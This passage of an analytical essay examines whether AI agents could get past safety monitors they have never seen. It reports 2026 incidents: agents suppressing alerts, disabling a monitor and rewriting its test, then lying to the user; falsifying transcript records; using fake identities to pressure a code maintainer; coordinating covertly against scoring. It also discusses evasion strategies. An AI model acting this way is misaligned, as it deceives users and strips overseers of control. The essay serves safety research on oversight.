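Sending a monitor's uncertain verdicts to a person catches attacks only if the monitor is unsure when it is fooled. Li and colleagues found some evidence that it is. In one attack on Jev, seven of 79 blocked requests got through, all with low confidence, so this rule would have caught all seven. Seven cases are too few to rely on, though, and an attacker that could see the confidence scores could search for attacks that raised them.

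People can be misled too. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, two annotators each checked 80 harmful replies that had fooled the automatic judges. They got only five of their 160 labels wrong, but in two of those cases the refusal sentence that had fooled the judges also fooled the annotator. These annotators had passed a calibration test and had a small sample to read, so someone working through hundreds of routine alerts a day might miss more.

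## What follows for a scheming agent facing a monitor it has never seen?

Research on jailbreaks lends itself to a worrying argument about scheming agents:

1. Language models can craft attacks without gradient access.
2. They get better at it as they become more capable.
3. Monitors share weaknesses with models that an agent knows, possibly including the agent's own model.
4. So a capable scheming agent could get a forbidden action past a monitor it has never seen.

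Fairly good evidence supports the first three statements, at least for chatbot targets, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. To get past an unseen monitor on the first attempt, an agent also needs to know which of its possible attacks will work. In most of the jailbreak experiments, the attacker learned this from the target.

### What the experiments supplied

Language models can clearly craft attacks that fool a monitor without gradient access. In nearly all of the experiments, though, researchers gave the attacker a goal, feedback from a judge on whether it had succeeded, many tries and no penalty for failing. A scheming agent would have its own goal but would have to find substitutes for the other three or manage without them.

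TAP did far worse with a weaker evaluator, and an agent that can't query its monitor has to evaluate its own attacks. The agent may be badly wrong about what the monitor looks for, or even about whether there is one.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing tried to fool a monitor that did not exist. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, by exploiting one specified vulnerability. Perhaps a third of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on about 1,300 transcripts that the group examined at OpenAI's offices, reports that agents worked out within hours how to compute the flags without solving the exercises. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a model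 would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this monitor, although OpenAI was not running one and the computed flags would have received full marks.

The link between general ability and attacking skill is strong, but Panfilov and co-authors allowed up to 25 attempts at each goal, so their result shows that more capable models are better at finding an attack that works over a series of attempts. It is less clear whether they are also better at predicting how an unfamiliar model will react to an untested attack. Without any queries, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human contestants against GPT-5.1, which is an encouraging sign for an attacker.

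The developer largely determines how many weaknesses a monitor shares with models the agent knows, and it has good practical reasons to use a model it already owns. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). An agent that ran on a similar model could use itself as a stand-in for the monitor. It could draft an action, consider whether it would flag that action, and revise the draft, all without querying the monitor. But OpenAI's monitor also read the agents' private reasoning, so it would have had access to this planning.

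A monitor may also fail without any skilled attack. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts and found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was analyzing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository, under a bland description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second copy, asked to look at the case, suggested that the first account might have been too harsh because other agents had approved the change. Nobody had tried to persuade either copy. A dedicated monitor might do better, since the investigators had asked for analysis rather than a verdict of safe or unsafe, and they got somewhat better results with different instructions.

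### One try, many tries and many checks

The table uses invented success rates to show how much an agent's chances depend on its situation.

| What the agent needs | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One success in 90 free, independent tries, at 5% each | 1 − 0.95⁹⁰ | 99% |
| Success at its only try, at 5% | 0.05 | 5% |
| To pass ten independent checks, at 90% each | 0.9¹⁰ | 35% |
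| To pass ten checks that all depend on one weakness, at 90% | 0.9 | 90% |

A method that almost never fails for a researcher with 90 free tries would almost always fail for an agent with one.

If all of an agent's attempts rely on the same flaw in the monitor, they succeed or fail together. This helps an agent that must pass many checks, but hurts an attacker that needs only one success. For example, if there is a 5% chance that the monitor has the flaw, the chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is still 5%.

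An agent with a long plan would need a very reliable attack. To have a 90% chance of getting through ten independent checks, it would have to pass each one about 99% of the time, or about 99.9% of the time for 100 checks. But some harmful plans are short, and an agent that only wants to copy a private folder might face a single check.

The independence of the checks depends on who or what does them. If one model reads ten similar actions under the same instructions, a single flaw could make it misjudge all ten. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a more varied series of checks: probes on a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people. But if a later layer examines only what an earlier one passes on, an agent that fools the earlier layer also avoids the later one.

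Penalties matter to an agent that weighs its options. If success is worth G to the agent and being caught costs it L, an attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth making only if

$$pG > (1-p)L$$

An attack with a 5% chance of success is worth trying only if the gain from success is more than 19 times the loss from failure, whereas at 90% the gain need only be more than a ninth of the loss.

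METR found that one agent in the ExploitGym tests prepared an experiment that would interfere with the scoring, then deleted it minutes before submitting its answer. The agent reasoned that the experiment had under a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of harming its own result. But a penalty doesn't deter an agent that has nothing left to lose or doesn't care about losing it. Other agents went ahead with experiments that were almost certain to ruin their own tasks if they failed, some because they thought their tasks were already lost and some because they wanted to help the other agents.

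Those agents also show a way around the limit of one attempt. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. For the riskiest experiments, they recruited agents that had nearly used up their budgets. Some recruits left scripts that reported on the scoring process after the recruits had shut down, which gave the group feedback that no single agent could have obtained.

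If 1,000 copies of an agent each made one attempt with a 5% chance of success, about 50 would get through and the monitor would flag the other 950 or so. If the copies acted one after another and the first flag stopped them all, the chance that at least one got through would be only 5%. So against a group of agents, a developer's speed of response can matter as much as the monitor's accuracy.

### What agents did to their monitors in 2026

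This arithmetic matters only if an agent tries to evade its monitor. Reports from 2026 describe several agents that acted against checks on their work, but hardly any tried to persuade a monitor.

*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes two cases from ordinary engineering work that OpenAI reported in October. In one, a researcher had told an agent to search Slack, the company's chat application, for material without posting anything there. When the safety monitor attached to its work stalled, the agent at first decided that this rule did not cover safety alerts, but then ordered a subagent, a second agent working under it, to suppress them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received an alert.

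In the other case, an agent was copying part of a program and had clear instructions never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a subagent, it softened the instruction to keeping the monitoring "as appropriate", and both agents then took that phrase as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced an automatic test that required the monitor to be present with one that required it to be absent. When the user asked whether the monitor was gone, the agent said it had not removed the monitor.

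One agent cut the link between the monitor and the people it was supposed to alert, and the other disabled the monitor, but neither changed a monitor's verdict. For an agent that can do it, this is a much better strategy than persuasion, because it takes no knowledge of the monitor's weaknesses and a single success removes every later check. How well a monitor resists misleading text matters only if the agent can't switch the monitor off. OpenAI has since specifically instructed Auto-Review, which checks its coding agents' actions, to block attempts to disable monitoring, so an agent should now have to fool Auto-Review before it can disable another monitor.

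The agents in the ExploitGym tests came closer to deceiving a monitor. At least 20% of those METR studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what a command had done. All the falsified records the investigators found were small tests. The agents wanted to change the evidence that the imagined monitor would read, rather than argue that their flags were legitimate. This would work even on a monitor with perfect judgement, if it trusted the record.

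The clearest attempt at persuasion targeted a person. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) concerns hacking exercises that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July with open internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's limits, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, reproduces a diagram from the institute's technical paper that includes a summary of the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to post a supporting comment from a second account a few minutes after its own, so the support would look independent.

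A human reviewer rejected the code. Reviewing code is a kind of monitoring, so the agent was trying to fool a real monitor, and it relied more on invented witnesses than on clever wording. The agent also tried to plant instructions for other people's AI coding tools. That is prompt injection, but those tools were potential victims and weren't monitoring the agent.

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that an unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its own work, to make itself disregard its normal constraints. The edited summaries resemble prompt injections, except that the model wrote them for itself.

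Probably none of these agents was scheming in the sense of pursuing hidden goals of its own. The agents in the two sets of hacking exercises were trying to complete the tasks people had given them. The UK institute can't yet say how far its agent understood that it was dealing with real people. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thinks its October cases could be "benign" over-persistence, but it has no satisfying explanation and is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. METR found that agents often reasoned about getting past automatic checks, but only rarely and weakly about escaping human notice.

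A monitor has to catch a falsified record whether the agent wanted a better score or something worse, but the motive affects when the agent acts. An agent that wants to pass a test will try whatever is available before its budget runs out, whereas a scheming agent could behave well for months and act only when its chances looked good. We can learn little about that kind of patience from the incidents so far.

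### How much secrecy protects a monitor

A developer shouldn't count on an agent's ignorance of how its monitor works. Security engineers follow the same principle when they design systems, because designs leak and attackers study them. The principle dates to 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy had a full description of the system. Only the key, which is short and easy to change, should have to stay secret.

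Details of monitors are already public. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, lists which kinds of request the system covers, which it can watch but not stop, and which it doesn't watch. Developers need to know this, but an agent with internet access can read it too, and later models may learn it in training.

A monitor also has no obvious equivalent of a cryptographic key. Its weights are secret, but a developer can't replace them quickly, and related models may have the same flaws. Choosing at random among several different monitors would work more like a key, since an agent could know the whole setup without knowing which monitor would check its next action.

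The ExploitGym agents didn't know how the scoring worked, so for a while they avoided relying on flags that would have passed. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how they were scored. A developer that keeps a monitor's design secret should therefore expect a determined agent to try to discover it.

Withholding verdicts from the agent is a separate measure, and Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't rule it out. Everyone knows how a bank card's four-digit PIN works, and there are only 10,000 possibilities, but a thief who gets three random guesses before the machine keeps the card has only a 0.03% chance of success. Similarly, a monitor can be well understood and still hard to fool if only people see its verdicts and each flag has consequences. Most of the published attacks depended on feedback and on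 attempts without consequences, which these two measures remove.

A silent monitor may act too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that its system works asynchronously, so an agent may have completed an action before the system identifies a concern. Checking each action beforehand can prevent the harm, but the agent then learns the verdict, so the developer would also have to end the run. OpenAI's guide similarly tells developers not to retry blocked work automatically, and it offers no general way to resume a conversation that the system has stopped. Because every false alarm would also end legitimate work, ending runs this way is practical only if false alarms are rare.

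Flags must also lead to action, because an agent can again make attempts without consequence if nobody responds. In 2026, some flags did not lead to action. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems, and that the company failed to act on several warning signs. Nothing automatically stopped either agent in the October cases.

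### Grounds for reassurance and for concern

The ExploitGym incident is frightening, but it also provides some of the best evidence for reassurance. More than a thousand agents spent days trying to fool a check they had never seen, and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. A single scheming agent would have far fewer resources. Yet the agents found no general way past the scoring in the period METR studied. This evidence is limited because many of the runs ended suddenly on 12 July, before the agents could finish. The check also did not exist, so nobody can say whether forged records would have fooled it.

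The incident at the UK's AISI adds another reason for confidence. The agent used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project. The unusual traffic alerted AISI's security team. AISI concedes that it had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran, so a general security tool caught the agent while it was deceiving people. An agent that has never seen its monitor doesn't know what other systems are watching, and some of them don't analyze its text at all.

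The failures on record don't show how often agents fail, which is the first reason for concern. All these agents were caught, and an agent that got past its monitor on the first attempt and left no other trace would not appear in any incident report.

A model can receive fewer flags for misbehaviour because it behaves better or because it hides more. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI regards Astra as better aligned, and its other tests point the same way, but Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than Sol's. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, adds that Astra can evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks. It calls a model that misbehaves less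 often but conceals it better "exactly the scary combination".

Reading the model's reasoning only partly resolves this. In Astra's system card, OpenAI (2026) uses "oversight gaming" for cases where a model reasons about how people grade or monitor it and then acts on that reasoning in a way that would undermine the result. OpenAI measures this from the model's chain of thought, so it would miss a model that games oversight without writing down its reasoning.

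A better approach is to test the monitor on cases where the developer already knows whether the model misbehaved. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Suppose such a test showed that the monitor caught 80% of an older model's misbehaviour but only 40% of a newer one's. If the newer model then received half as many flags in ordinary work, it would be misbehaving as often as the older one.
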